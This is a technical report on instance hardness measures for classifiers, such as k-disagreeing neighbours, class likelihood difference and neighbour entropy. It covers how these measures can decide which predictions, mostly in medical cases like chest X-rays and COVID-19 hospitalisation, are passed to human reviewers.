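# Using Instance Hardness Measures to Defer Classifier Decisions to Human Review

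## What instance hardness is and why a classifier would defer

Instance hardness is the likelihood that a classifier will mislabel a particular input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as X-rays, patient records or emails, into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training data, which are earlier inputs with their correct labels. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on certain kinds of input. If an organisation can tell in advance which inputs those are, it can pass them to a person and let the classifier decide the rest.

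In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network did well overall, with an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who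 most needed the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Other classifiers have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the gap in two X-ray collections, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77 in one configuration. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) put a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a more recent medical image model, and measured a smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This result is tentative because some of their drain labels were wrong. Three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one.

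A hospital that sends a radiologist only the cases where the classifier has low confidence might well miss some collapsed lungs. Confidence is usually the probability the classifier assigns to the class it picks. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the predicted probability of pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was visible, whether or not the patient had the disease. With only two classes, a low probability of disease is a high probability of no disease, so the classifier can be confident that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is healthy. Pedersen and colleagues also found their classifiers overconfident. In a calibrated classifier, 80% of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.8 have the disease, and none of their classifiers met that standard. A hardness score can draw on other information, such as the labels of similar past cases, so it may catch errors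 that confidence misses.

### The definition

The definition comes from Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), and Paiva, Valeriano and colleagues (2021), in *PyHard*, restate it. Take an example x with true label y, and train n different learning algorithms. Each resulting model assigns some probability p to the true label. Then:

IH(x, y) = 1 − (1/n) × [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + pₙ(y | x)]

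An instance's hardness is one minus the average probability that a set of models gives its true label. If three models give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the hardness is 0.4. Hardness is 0 when every model gives the true label a probability of 1, and it is 1 when every model gives that label a probability of 0.

The models must not have x in their training data, since a flexible model could memorise x's label. Retraining every algorithm once per example would solve this but would take too much computation. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) instead split the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every example has a score. They repeat this five times, with seven algorithms.

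Using several algorithms matters because each has its own weaknesses. A method that can only draw straight boundaries between classes will fail on examples that a more flexible one gets right. Averaging reduces the effect of these weaknesses and leaves the difficulty that the algorithms share, which more plausibly comes from the data. The drawback for deferral is that the hospital runs one classifier, and the average over seven may not match that classifier's own chance of error.

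The formula also includes the true label, y. Nobody has that label for a new X-ray, so a deferral system has to estimate instance hardness.

Hardness is also relative to the recorded label, a limit that better estimates cannot remove. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and learned that asthma lowers it. The records did show this, because doctors had treated the asthma patients aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given those patients lower priority. A hardness score would probably not flag this mistake, which lies in how the hospital would use the predictions. The predictions themselves agree with the recorded outcomes.

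### Whether an example is hard, and why

Instance hardness indicates whether models tend to get an example wrong, but not why. To look for the cause, researchers compute hardness measures from the data. Each measure captures one possible source of difficulty.

The most important measure here is k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN), the share of an example's k nearest neighbours whose label differs from the example's own true label. The nearest neighbours are the stored examples most similar to it, such as the past patients whose age, symptoms and test results are closest to hers. If a patient went to hospital and four of the five most similar patients did not, her kDN is 0.8. Similarity can be measured in different ways. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes kDN on raw pixels to capture difficulty in the data, and separately on each layer of a network's internal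 representations. It also estimates difficulty for humans from how often human annotators disagree with the given label. Difficulty for humans can differ from difficulty for the classifier, and deferral depends on this difference because it helps most with inputs that are hard for the classifier and easy for a person.

Paiva and colleagues used hardness measures to investigate why some COVID-19 cases were hard to classify. They computed instance hardness and thirteen hardness measures for 5,156 people with the disease in the Brazilian city of São José dos Campos, half of whom went on to need hospital care. Most cases were easy. Three clusters were hard, and all had high kDN, meaning that these people resembled patients with the opposite outcome. The researchers then checked the original records. One cluster contained people wrongly labelled as not hospitalised and others who had sought care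 too late. Another contained people who were hospitalised despite having few and mild recorded symptoms. Some symptoms may have been missing from their forms.

A high score can therefore have different causes. If the form is incomplete, deferral is worthwhile because a nurse can call the patient and get the missing information. If the stored label is wrong, the classifier may have been right, and the remedy is to correct the record.

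### Deferral, coverage and accepted error

Deferral means passing an input to a human reviewer instead of acting on the classifier's prediction. The technical literature mostly uses the term "reject option", and Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of that literature to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, distinguishes deferral from abstention because a deferred case still gets a decision from a human. In *GLiDE* (2026), abstention is an "I don't know" answer that the model learns to give, while deferral is a rule that the model's user imposes afterwards. Sending cases to human review based on a hardness threshold is deferral under both definitions.

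Two quantities describe how such a rule performs:

- Coverage is the share of all inputs that the classifier decides itself.
- Accepted error is the classifier's error rate on those inputs alone.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 1,000 X-rays wrong, and a hospital defers 200 of the 1,000, including 50 of the 90 errors. Coverage is 80%, and accepted error falls from 9% to 5% (40 of 800). Many papers call accepted error "selective risk". *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines it more generally as the average loss on the covered inputs, so that a missed disease can count for more than a false alarm.

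A classifier that rejects more cases is usually more accurate on the rest. Valeriano and colleagues trained a model on Brazilian dengue records from 2023 to predict who would need hospital care, and tested it on records from early 2024. With no rejection, the model found 85.5% of the patients who needed care. When it had to be at least 94% confident, it ruled on only 58% of the patients who needed care and 25% of those who did not, but it found 97.6% of the patients needing care among those it ruled on. After the researchers removed a small share of the hardest examples from the training data, the same cut-off let the model rule on 90% of the patients who needed care and 80% of those who did not, and the share it found fell to 90.1%. In a second test, on COVID-19 patients from another hospital, a model trained without removing hard examples rejected every case at a confidence cut-off of 0.88.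 The study used hardness to clean the training data and confidence to decide which cases to reject, whereas this report is about using hardness to decide which cases to defer.

The simple way to defer decisions is to add a rule to a classifier that has already been trained. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that this works with existing models, but the model cannot adapt to the cases it will never have to decide. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a more ambitious alternative called "learning to defer", in which developers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, taking into account how accurate the human experts are and what their time costs.

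### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a prediction. One, ambiguity rejection, applies when the model cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and labels. This often happens because the classes overlap, as when two patients have identical forms but only one needs a bed. Class overlap was also the main source of hardness in the 2014 study. Ambiguity rejection also applies when the model is too simple for the true pattern. More training data of the same kind does not help in either case.

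Novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a rare case, the output of a broken sensor, or an input designed to mislead the classifier. The model has to extrapolate for these inputs, so its confidence is unreliable.

Some methods automatically distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, at an error level the user picks. In a two-class problem, a set with one label is a usable prediction, a set with both labels signals ambiguity, and an empty set signals novelty.

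kDN does not do this. It counts disagreement among neighbours and ignores how far away they are. Every input has k nearest neighbours, including a blank image from a faulty scanner, and if all five happen to be healthy lungs then nothing disagrees and the image looks easy. Neighbour disagreement is in essence an ambiguity score. Methods that measure how densely the training data surround an input have the reverse gap: Hendrickx and colleagues note that they pick up novelty and typically cannot recover how inputs relate to labels. A system that needs protection from both kinds of error needs both kinds of score, or at least a limit on how distant a neighbour may be.

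It is unclear which kind the X-rays without drains are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The misread images therefore tended to cluster, which is encouraging for any score based on an input's neighbors. But kDN would flag them only if healthy lungs were also among those neighbors, and the clustering did not test that. The same method did not usefully separate the groups in a second collection, of bone and joint X-rays.

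Distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on, can also undermine a deferral rule that worked in development. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites a chest X-ray model whose AUC was 0.87 on images from the same collection as its training data and 0.74 on images from another collection.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier err. One example, which SecurityWeek reports from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is lane markings that confuse self-driving cars. The NIST (2025) taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows. For deferral, it matters a great deal whether the attacker knows about the deferral rule as well as the classifier.

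### The steps of a deferral system

In operation, a system that defers on hardness goes through four steps.

1. Score: compute a number for the incoming input that stands in for its hardness, without the true label.
2. Threshold: compare that number with a cut-off, which someone has chosen beforehand on labelled data that the classifier did not train on.
3. Route: act on the prediction if the score is below the cut-off, and otherwise send the input to a reviewer.
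4. Check: measure accepted error on the inputs that the classifier decided, and measure how often the reviewers were right about the others.

The second half of the check is easy to leave out because coverage and accepted error can both look good without it. *READY or Not* counts human review as part of the system under evaluation, which seems right. If the radiologist misses the same untreated lung that the network would have missed, the deferral takes up her time without helping the patient.

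## Choosing a hardness measure

A deferral system needs a score based on some measure of hardness. *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity* (Cook, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) collects 30 such measures from 39 papers. Most use an example's true label, so a hospital can compute them only for cases it has already stored. The choice of measure still matters for new patients, because one of these measures can be adapted into a score that needs no label.

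### k-disagreeing neighbours

For an example x with true label y:

kDN(x) = (number of x's k nearest neighbours whose label is not y) / k

In *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, the 2014 study that defined instance hardness, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier find the neighbours by Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two examples when each feature is one axis. With k = 5, kDN can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

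A high kDN means that many of an example's nearest neighbours have a different label, which can happen for several reasons. Where two classes overlap, the neighbours are a mixture of both and kDN tends to be middling. If someone recorded the wrong label for the example, most neighbours have the correct label and kDN is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for an outlier whose features resemble another class, such as a patient with mild symptoms who still needed a bed. An example of a rare class can have a high kDN because the data contain few others of its class.

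A kDN of 0.5 suggests overlap, and a kDN of 1 suggests a wrong label or an outlier, but kDN can't be used to tell which of those two it is. The researchers who studied the Brazilian COVID-19 cases had to go back to the original records to find out.

### Four alternatives

In *Instance hardness measures for classification and regression problems*, Torquette, Nunes and colleagues (2024) rewrote the common measures so that a high value always means a hard example. The measures below are given in their versions.

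Class likelihood difference (CLD) compares how typical the example's features are of its own class with how typical they are of the best-fitting other class:

CLD(x) = (1 − [fit to own class − best fit to any other class]) / 2

To calculate the fit, one estimates how common each feature value is within the class and multiplies these probabilities. Every class gets the same prior weight, so a rare class is not penalised for being rare. If a patient's record fits her own class at 0.2 and the other class at 0.6, her CLD is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. A high value suggests overlap between the classes or a wrong label. The calculation uses every example of each class, so a few wrong labels nearby hardly change the result. But it treats the features as independent, so it misses patterns that exist only in combinations of features, such as two drugs that are dangerous only together.

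Disjunct class percentage (DCP) uses a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups called leaves by asking a series of questions (is the patient over 60? does she have a fever?). DCP is the share of examples in x's leaf that do not have x's label. If a patient's leaf contains 20 patients and 5 of them have her label, her DCP is 0.75. The tree is pruned to keep only its more useful questions, so DCP measures overlap on a few informative features. DCP also rises when x is mislabeled, or when x belongs to a rare class and the common class dominates its leaf.

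Tree depth (TD) is the number of questions it takes to reach x's leaf in an unpruned decision tree, divided by the number for the deepest leaf. A high value suggests that x is an exception, since it takes many questions to separate it from the examples around it. It may be an outlier or have the wrong label, or the true boundary between the classes may be intricate. Once the tree is built, an example's depth can be found without knowing its label.

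The distance ratio, which the literature calls N2, compares the nearest example of the same class with the nearest example of another class. Torquette and colleagues' formula simplifies to:

N2(x) = distance to nearest same-class example / (that distance + distance to nearest other-class example)

If a patient's nearest neighbor with the same outcome is at distance 3 and the nearest with the opposite outcome is at distance 1, N2 is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Values around 0.5 are typical near a border between classes, and values near 1 suggest a wrong label or an outlier inside another class. Belonging to a rare class also raises a patient's N2, because the nearest other patient in that class may be far away.

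CLD and N2 handle isolated inputs somewhat better than kDN, which ignores distance. When an input is very far from all the stored examples, the two distances that N2 compares are almost equal, so N2 is about 0.5. The class likelihoods that CLD compares are both near zero, so CLD is also about 0.5. But ordinary overlap between classes also gives values near 0.5, so neither measure replaces a check for novelty.

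The table lists these causes alongside how strongly each measure correlated with instance hardness in the 2014 study. Smith and colleagues defined CLD and DCP so that high values meant easy instances, which made their correlations negative, but the table omits the minus signs.

| Measure | High when | Main causes | Correlation with how often algorithms err | Correlation with hardness from model scores |
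|---|---|---|---|---|
| kDN | neighbours have other labels | overlap, wrong label, outlier among another class, rare class | 0.830 | 0.875 |
| CLD | features are more typical of another class | overlap, wrong label | 0.660 | 0.767 |
| DCP | the tree groups it with other classes | overlap on a few features, wrong label, rare class | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| TD (unpruned) | the tree needs many questions | exception, intricate boundary | 0.475 | 0.513 |
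| N2 | another class is nearer than its own | border case, wrong label, rare class | not tested | not tested |

### What makes examples hard

Smith and colleagues wanted to know which examples algorithms get wrong and why. They ran nine learning algorithms on 64 data sets with over 190,000 examples in total. To make the nine varied, they took 20 common algorithms, measured how often each pair made different predictions, grouped the similar ones and kept one from each group. The nine included a neural network, naive Bayes (which combines the features as CLD does), a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote). They scored each example with the same rotation as Valeriano and colleagues, but used ten parts instead of five and repeated the rotation five times.

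At least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5% of the examples, and all nine misclassified 2.3%. Only 38.3% were easy enough for every algorithm to get right every time. A hospital therefore can't defer every case that some algorithm might get wrong, since that would be most of them. It needs a measure that ranks cases well. Switching to another of the nine algorithms would not help with the 2.3% that all of them misclassified, but a person might help if she has information that the recorded features lack.

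To find the cause of hardness, Smith and colleagues compared it with nine measures using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. They computed an example's hardness in two ways, from how often the algorithms misclassified it and from the scores the models gave its true label. kDN had the strongest correlation of any single measure with both versions of hardness. The measures that use all the features to detect class overlap generally had the strongest correlations, and they concluded that class overlap is a main cause of hardness. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018), a survey of complexity measures, cites their work and calls kDN "very effective".

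kDN and hardness agree partly because three of the nine algorithms used to measure hardness also rely on an example's neighbours. One of them, 5-NN, predicts the most common label among the five nearest. But this overlap can't be the main explanation, because hardness computed from the random forest's scores alone has a higher correlation with kDN (0.852) than hardness computed from 5-NN's (0.771), and a random forest does not look up neighbours.

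A bigger problem for deferral is that the 0.830 correlation is with the errors of nine algorithms combined, whereas a hospital typically runs one. The correlation between kDN and the errors of a single algorithm ranged from 0.545 for naive Bayes to 0.716 for NNge, one of the neighbour-based methods. Part of the drop is probably noise, because each algorithm classified each example only five times, which gives a rough estimate of its error frequency. Still, the lower figures better indicate how well kDN would work for one classifier, and at those correlations it would rank many errors badly.

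kDN's usefulness also depends on the data. Its correlation with score-based hardness was above 0.75 in about half of the data sets and reached 0.935 in one of them. On the passengers of the Titanic it was only 0.356, while DCP managed 0.888. The Titanic data describe each passenger by a handful of categories, so many passengers are probably identical on paper and "nearest" means little. On a data set of spoken vowels, kDN reached 0.364 and no measure did better than 0.521.

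An example can be hard to classify even when it looks easy on several hardness measures. In the "colon" data set, the algorithms misclassified one example 84% of the time, although most of its neighbours shared its label, as did 98% of the examples in its decision-tree leaf, and its features fitted its class as well as possible. A deferral rule based on any of these measures would not have sent that example to human review.

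A linear model that combined all nine measures raised the correlation from 0.830 to 0.885 for error frequency, and from 0.875 to 0.938 for score-based hardness. The gain is real but modest for the extra work. Two of the nine measures depend only on how common the example's true class is, and a new patient's true class is unknown.

### Rare classes

Smith and colleagues counted an example as belonging to a minority class if its class was not the largest in its data set. This gave 92,669 minority examples and 97,469 majority examples. Average hardness was 0.41 for the minority examples and 0.16 for the majority ones, and average kDN was 0.35 and 0.17 respectively.

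The researchers argue that rarity makes existing overlap worse rather than making an example hard by itself. They compare two examples from a chess data set, both with a kDN of 0.64 and almost identical values on the other overlap measures. The algorithms misclassified the one from the largest class 24% of the time and the one from a smaller class 49% of the time, although the average scores for their true labels were about the same. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a classifier tends to pick the more common class, so it is more likely to misclassify the rare example. A single pair is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the averages. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) supports the argument with artificial data, where overlap and imbalance harmed classification most when both were present.

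For deferral, this means that patients with the same kDN, or share of disagreeing neighbours, can have different risks of a wrong prediction. The risk is higher for patients from a rare class, which in medicine is often the disease, than for patients from a common class.

### How accuracy falls as kDN rises

A correlation summarises a whole ranking, but someone setting a cut-off needs to know how often a classifier is right at each level of kDN. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, measured this on 30 data sets. They compared 7-NN, which predicts the most common label among the seven nearest neighbours, with 18 versions of a more elaborate method, dynamic selection. This method trains a pool of classifiers (here 100 simple ones) and, for each new input, picks those that seem most reliable near that input, usually judging by their performance on its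 nearest stored neighbours.

The researchers also used k = 7 for kDN, so the test examples fall into eight groups, from no disagreeing neighbours to seven. When kDN was below 0.4, 7-NN was the most accurate method. At about 0.7, where five of the seven neighbours disagree, its accuracy was around 5%, and above that it was zero. The best dynamic selection methods were still right more than half the time at 0.7.

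7-NN collapses mostly because it predicts by a vote of the same seven neighbours that kDN counts. With two classes, it must be wrong whenever four or more of those neighbours have a different label from the instance. The 5% presumably comes from data sets with more than two classes, where two votes can be enough to win. Because 7-NN and kDN use the same neighbours, 7-NN's lead below 0.4 is also weak evidence of its quality.

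The result for dynamic selection is more informative, because those methods use the neighbours only to choose which classifiers to rely on. It shows that kDN is not a probability of error. A stronger classifier gets many cases right even when most of the neighbours have other labels, because it can draw a boundary between them. If a hospital with such a classifier deferred every case at a kDN of 0.7, more than half of the deferred predictions would have been correct. Deferring these cases may still be a good use of a doctor's time, because errors are much more common among them than over all cases, where the best method's average accuracy was about 84%. But the hospital has to set the cut-off using its own classifier, because a cut-off tuned for a weak classifier would defer too many cases for a strong one.

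Cruz and colleagues suggest a two-step system for future work, which would send easy inputs to 7-NN and hard ones to dynamic selection. This is close to deferral, except that hard inputs go to a better classifier instead of a human reviewer. It faces the same obstacle as deferral, because the true label is not available when the system has to judge how hard an input is.

### Later comparisons

Torquette and colleagues tested which measure responds to which kind of difficulty. They generated artificial data sets and varied one property at a time: the number of examples, the number of features, the number of classes, the distance between the classes, or the share of flipped labels. They then compared each measure with the hardness estimated by seven classifiers.

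Nearly every measure except tree depth rose clearly as the classes overlapped more. Flipped labels produced much the same pattern, which makes sense because a flipped label puts an example of one class in the middle of another. kDN and DCP responded to overlap, flipped labels and a growing number of classes. CLD was among the most effective measures throughout. Tree depth was weak in most of the tests.

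CLD probably did well partly because of the test data. Each class was a round cloud of points whose features varied independently, as CLD assumes. On the real data in the 2014 study, kDN clearly outperformed CLD.

N2 responded to all five kinds of difficulty, but it can rise even when most examples are still easy for the classifiers. This happened when the researchers added features while keeping the number of examples fixed. The data became sparser, so every example was far from its own class as well as from the others. A hospital that adds fifty lab values to its records could therefore see its N2 scores rise with no change in its error rate, and would need to reset the cut-off.

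In *Dynamic disagreeing neighbors*, Aceña, Lancho and colleagues (2025) criticise kDN for using the same k everywhere and for giving coarse estimates, because it can take only a few values. Their measure adapts the neighbourhood to the density of the data around the example and weights neighbours by distance. On 65 two-class data sets, it tracked classifier performance more steadily than kDN and better predicted how well classifiers would do on a data set.

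Both objections matter for deferral. The evidence for the new measure is less direct because it concerns whole data sets, while deferral depends only on how cases rank within a data set. A measure can correctly indicate that one hospital's data are harder than another's and still rank the patients within each hospital no better than kDN does. Preferring the newer measure on this ground would require comparing the two on individual cases.

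Cook and colleagues compared how seven measures rank individual text examples. They trained 220 neural networks on five tasks, such as estimating people's anxiety or trust in doctors from what they had written, and detecting depression from interview transcripts. One measure was instance hardness, computed with a pool of seven classifiers. Another came from item response theory, a method for estimating the difficulty of exam questions, with the models treated as the students. Training loss required the least computation of the measures that come from training. It is the penalty a network receives for each example while it learns, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.2.

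Training loss ranked the examples much as the more computationally demanding measures did. A network computes the loss anyway, so storing it adds almost no computation, whereas the pool needs seven additional models. The similar ranking is partly expected because, for a single model, instance hardness is one minus the probability of the true label. Loss also falls as that probability rises, so the two produce the same order. The experiment also showed that this order largely matches the rankings from a pool of different classifiers and from measures built on other principles.

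Loss also suits deferral because it reflects the classifier that the hospital will use. But a flexible network can eventually memorise even a wrong label, which makes the loss on that example low. Networks tend to learn the easy and correctly labelled examples first, so losses from early in training are more informative than the final ones. The comparison did not include kDN as a separate measure, so it does not show whether loss would rank cases better than kDN. A new patient has no training loss, so any deferral rule would have to infer one from the losses of similar stored patients.

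### What speaks for each measure

kDN is the best default. It had the strongest correlation with hardness on real data and requires no extra model. A doctor can also inspect the reason for a high score, because the disagreeing neighbours are actual past patients. DCP deserves a try when the data consist of a few categories, as with the Titanic. CLD is a reasonable second opinion when the features are roughly independent, and it is less sensitive to wrong labels in the neighbourhood. The case for tree depth is weak in both the real and the artificial data. Stored training loss is the obvious candidate when the classifier is a neural network that the hospital trains itself.

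N2 is continuous, so it can separate patients who tie on kDN, but it depends on only two stored examples. Suppose a patient's nearest neighbour, at distance 1, is mislabelled, while the next four, at distance 2 or more, share her label. Her kDN is only 0.2, but her N2 is 0.67, which makes her look like a hard case.

Ties on kDN are common when k is small. *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection* (Souza, Sabourin and colleagues, 2022) used kDN with k = 5 to rank an input's neighbours from hardest to easiest. kDN changed the order less often than a measure with finer values did, probably because so many neighbours had equal scores. Ties also limit where the cut-off can be set. With k = 5 there are only six possible scores, so moving the cut-off by one step may send a large block of patients to review.

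A larger k gives finer scores but can raise the scores of cases in small groups. Suppose a hospital has stored only three X-rays of a certain kind of collapsed lung, all close together and surrounded by X-rays of healthy lungs. With k = 2, each of the three has a kDN of 0. With k = 7, each has five healthy lungs among its seven nearest neighbours, so its kDN is 0.71. The higher score is right if the classifier has not learned to recognise this group, but otherwise it wastes a reviewer's time. Researchers usually use k = 5 or 7, and it makes sense to try several values and keep the one whose scores best rank the classifier's errors on held-out data.

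The choice of distance may matter as much as the choice of k. Euclidean distance combines differences across all features, so a feature with a large numerical range, such as a blood cell count, will outweigh age unless someone rescales them. For images, distances between raw pixels can reflect the exposure or the patient's position more than the disease. Distances between a network's internal features avoid some of this but may carry over the network's mistakes. For instance, the pneumothorax network could place an untreated lung mostly among other lungs without drains, whatever their diagnosis.

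Class imbalance is harder to deal with. In five of the 64 imbalanced data sets that Souza and colleagues studied, no minority example had at least four of its five nearest neighbours in its own class. A rule that deferred every case with a kDN above 0.2 would have sent all the minority examples in those five data sets to a reviewer. The researchers propose dividing kDN by the share of the data belonging to the opposite class, then mapping the result to a score between 0 and 1. When the minority class makes up 25% of the data, a kDN of 0.6 becomes about 0.44 for a minority example and 0.71 for a majority one.

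This correction was designed to stop dynamic selection from discarding minority examples when it evaluates its classifiers, and it helped with that task. On the 28 data sets where fewer than half of the minority examples were safely surrounded by others of their class, it raised the G-mean, an average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 0.609 to 0.667. On the 36 easier data sets, it slightly lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.835 to 0.823.

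For deferral, the correction probably adjusts scores in the wrong direction. It makes minority examples look easier, but Smith and colleagues found them harder, including in the chess pair with equal kDN. A hospital that wants to catch the classifier's errors should keep the uncorrected score and check separately how many rare-class patients get past the cut-off with a wrong prediction.

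## Scoring an input whose true label is unknown

kDN needs an example's true label, so a hospital can compute it only for patients whose outcome it already knows. For a new patient, it can still find the most similar past patients and look up their outcomes, but it has no true label to compare them with.

Every test example has a label during development, so it is easy to forget that a new input has none. *iStructTab* (2026), which presents a model that classifies lesions from images and patient data, tests a rule that accepts a prediction only if the true class scores higher than every other class by some margin. This rule can accept only correct predictions, because the true class has the highest score exactly when the prediction is right. The error rate on the accepted cases was therefore essentially 0% at every cut-off. The most lenient cut-off accepted about 86% of cases, which is simply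 the model's accuracy to within about a point. The paper acknowledges that a clinic would need a substitute it can compute without the label. Some errors would get past that substitute.

A hospital can score hardness without the true label in three ways. It can measure how mixed the neighbours' labels are, compare those labels with the classifier's prediction, or train a model to predict hardness from the patient's features.

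### Neighbour entropy and prediction disagreement

Neighbour entropy measures how mixed the labels are. To calculate it, one finds the input's k nearest neighbours in the reference set (the stored labelled examples) and works out the share of them in each class. Then:

entropy(x) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of neighbours in class 1, p₂ the share in class 2, and so on. A class with no neighbours adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when all the neighbours belong to one class and highest when the classes are equally common. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69 nats for two classes and 1.10 for three, so a cut-off chosen for a two-class problem doesn't carry over to a problem with more classes.

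Prediction disagreement uses the predicted class where kDN uses the true label:

prediction disagreement(x) = (number of x's k nearest neighbours whose label is not the predicted class) / k

The idea predates the term. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) mentions various simple certainty measures for nearest-neighbour classifiers, based on the labels of an input's neighbours. If a classifier predicts by a vote of the same k neighbours, prediction disagreement is the share of votes against the winning label.

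Suppose k is 10 and there are two classes, blue for patients who went home and red for patients who needed a bed. The table gives the scores for two new patients, one with seven blue neighbours and three red ones, and one with ten blue neighbours.

| Neighbours | True label | Prediction | kDN | Neighbour entropy (nats) | Prediction disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 blue, 3 red | blue | blue | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
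| 7 blue, 3 red | red | blue | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 7 blue, 3 red | blue | red | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 7 blue, 3 red | red | red | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 10 blue | blue | red | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 blue | red | blue | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy is the same in the first four rows because it depends only on the neighbours. It flags patients for whom either outcome is plausible, and it would defer this patient whether or not the classifier is right about her.

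Prediction disagreement depends on the classifier's answer. In a two-class problem, it equals kDN when the prediction is right and 1 − kDN when the prediction is wrong. kDN correlates with errors because misclassified examples tend to have a high kDN, but those errors have a low prediction disagreement. An error with a kDN of 0.7 has a prediction disagreement of 0.3, the same as a correct prediction with a kDN of 0.3. The strong correlation in the previous section between kDN and the algorithms' errors therefore provides little evidence of how well prediction disagreement would catch errors.

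With two classes, the two substitutes rank inputs identically as long as the classifier predicts the majority label among the neighbours. Their rankings differ when it predicts the other label, as in the fifth row, where entropy is 0 and prediction disagreement is 1. Deferring such cases makes sense if the classifier is about as good as a majority vote of the neighbours. It makes less sense for a stronger classifier, since Cruz and colleagues found that good methods are often right when most neighbours have another label. The hospital can compute both scores from one neighbour search and check on labelled data which better ranks its classifier's errors.

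The last row is the serious failure. The patient needed a bed, but the classifier predicted that she would go home, and all ten of the most similar patients did go home. Her kDN is 1 but both substitutes are 0, so she looks like the easiest kind of case. No other formula based on those ten labels and the prediction would help, because it would give her the same score as every other patient who was predicted to go home and whose ten neighbours all did. Most of those predictions are presumably right. An X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung among X-rays of healthy lungs would be another such case.

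### A model that predicts hardness

The simplest learned substitute is a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class. The hospital uses the true labels to compute kDN, or another hardness measure, for every stored patient. It trains the model to estimate that value from the patient's features, then applies the model to new patients, for whom only the features are available.

Such a model has most of the same limits as entropy. If each of the ten patients in the neighbourhood with seven blue and three red has a similar mix of neighbours, the blue patients have a kDN of about 0.3 and the red ones about 0.7. A model that can't tell them apart by their features does best to predict the average, which is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. With two classes, this average is 0 when the neighbourhood is all blue and never exceeds 0.5, so the model will rarely predict the very high kDN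 of an outlier or a mislabelled patient. If the model could tell the blue patients from the red ones, the classifier probably could too.

The model can also learn a different target, such as whether the hospital's classifier misclassified each stored patient when that patient was not in its training data. This target is more relevant to deferral because it concerns the classifier in use.

### How closely the substitutes follow the original measures

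*An Instance Level Analysis of Classification Difficulty for Unlabeled Data* (Ueda, Rivolli and Lorena, 2024) tests neighbour entropy and learned predictors on five data sets. One is artificial, with three overlapping classes. The other four cover diabetes, heart disease, and COVID-19 patients at two large hospitals in the São Paulo area. In the COVID-19 data, a severe case means a hospital stay of at least 14 days or death. The paper treats each example in turn as unlabelled, with all the others as the reference set and k = 10, and computes the Spearman correlation between each label-free score and the original measure, which uses the label.

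They also adapted DCP to use the entropy of the labels in the patient's decision-tree leaf, and CLD to compare the best-fitting class with the second best. Their version of N2 divides the distance to the nearest stored example by the distance to the nearest example of any other class, so the score is close to 1 when two classes are almost equally near. Tree depth needed almost no change.

Unlike entropy, the adapted N2 may catch both ambiguous and novel inputs with the same cut-off, because its score approaches the maximum for an input very far from everything in the reference set. This requires the input to be far away in the features used to compute the distance, but a neural network can map a strange image close to an ordinary one.

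On the four medical data sets, the adapted measures almost always correlated with the originals more strongly than the learned predictors did. On the artificial data, the learned predictors did better for most measures. They were random forests with default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap on the medical data. Since the adapted measures are also simpler to compute, they are the better starting point.

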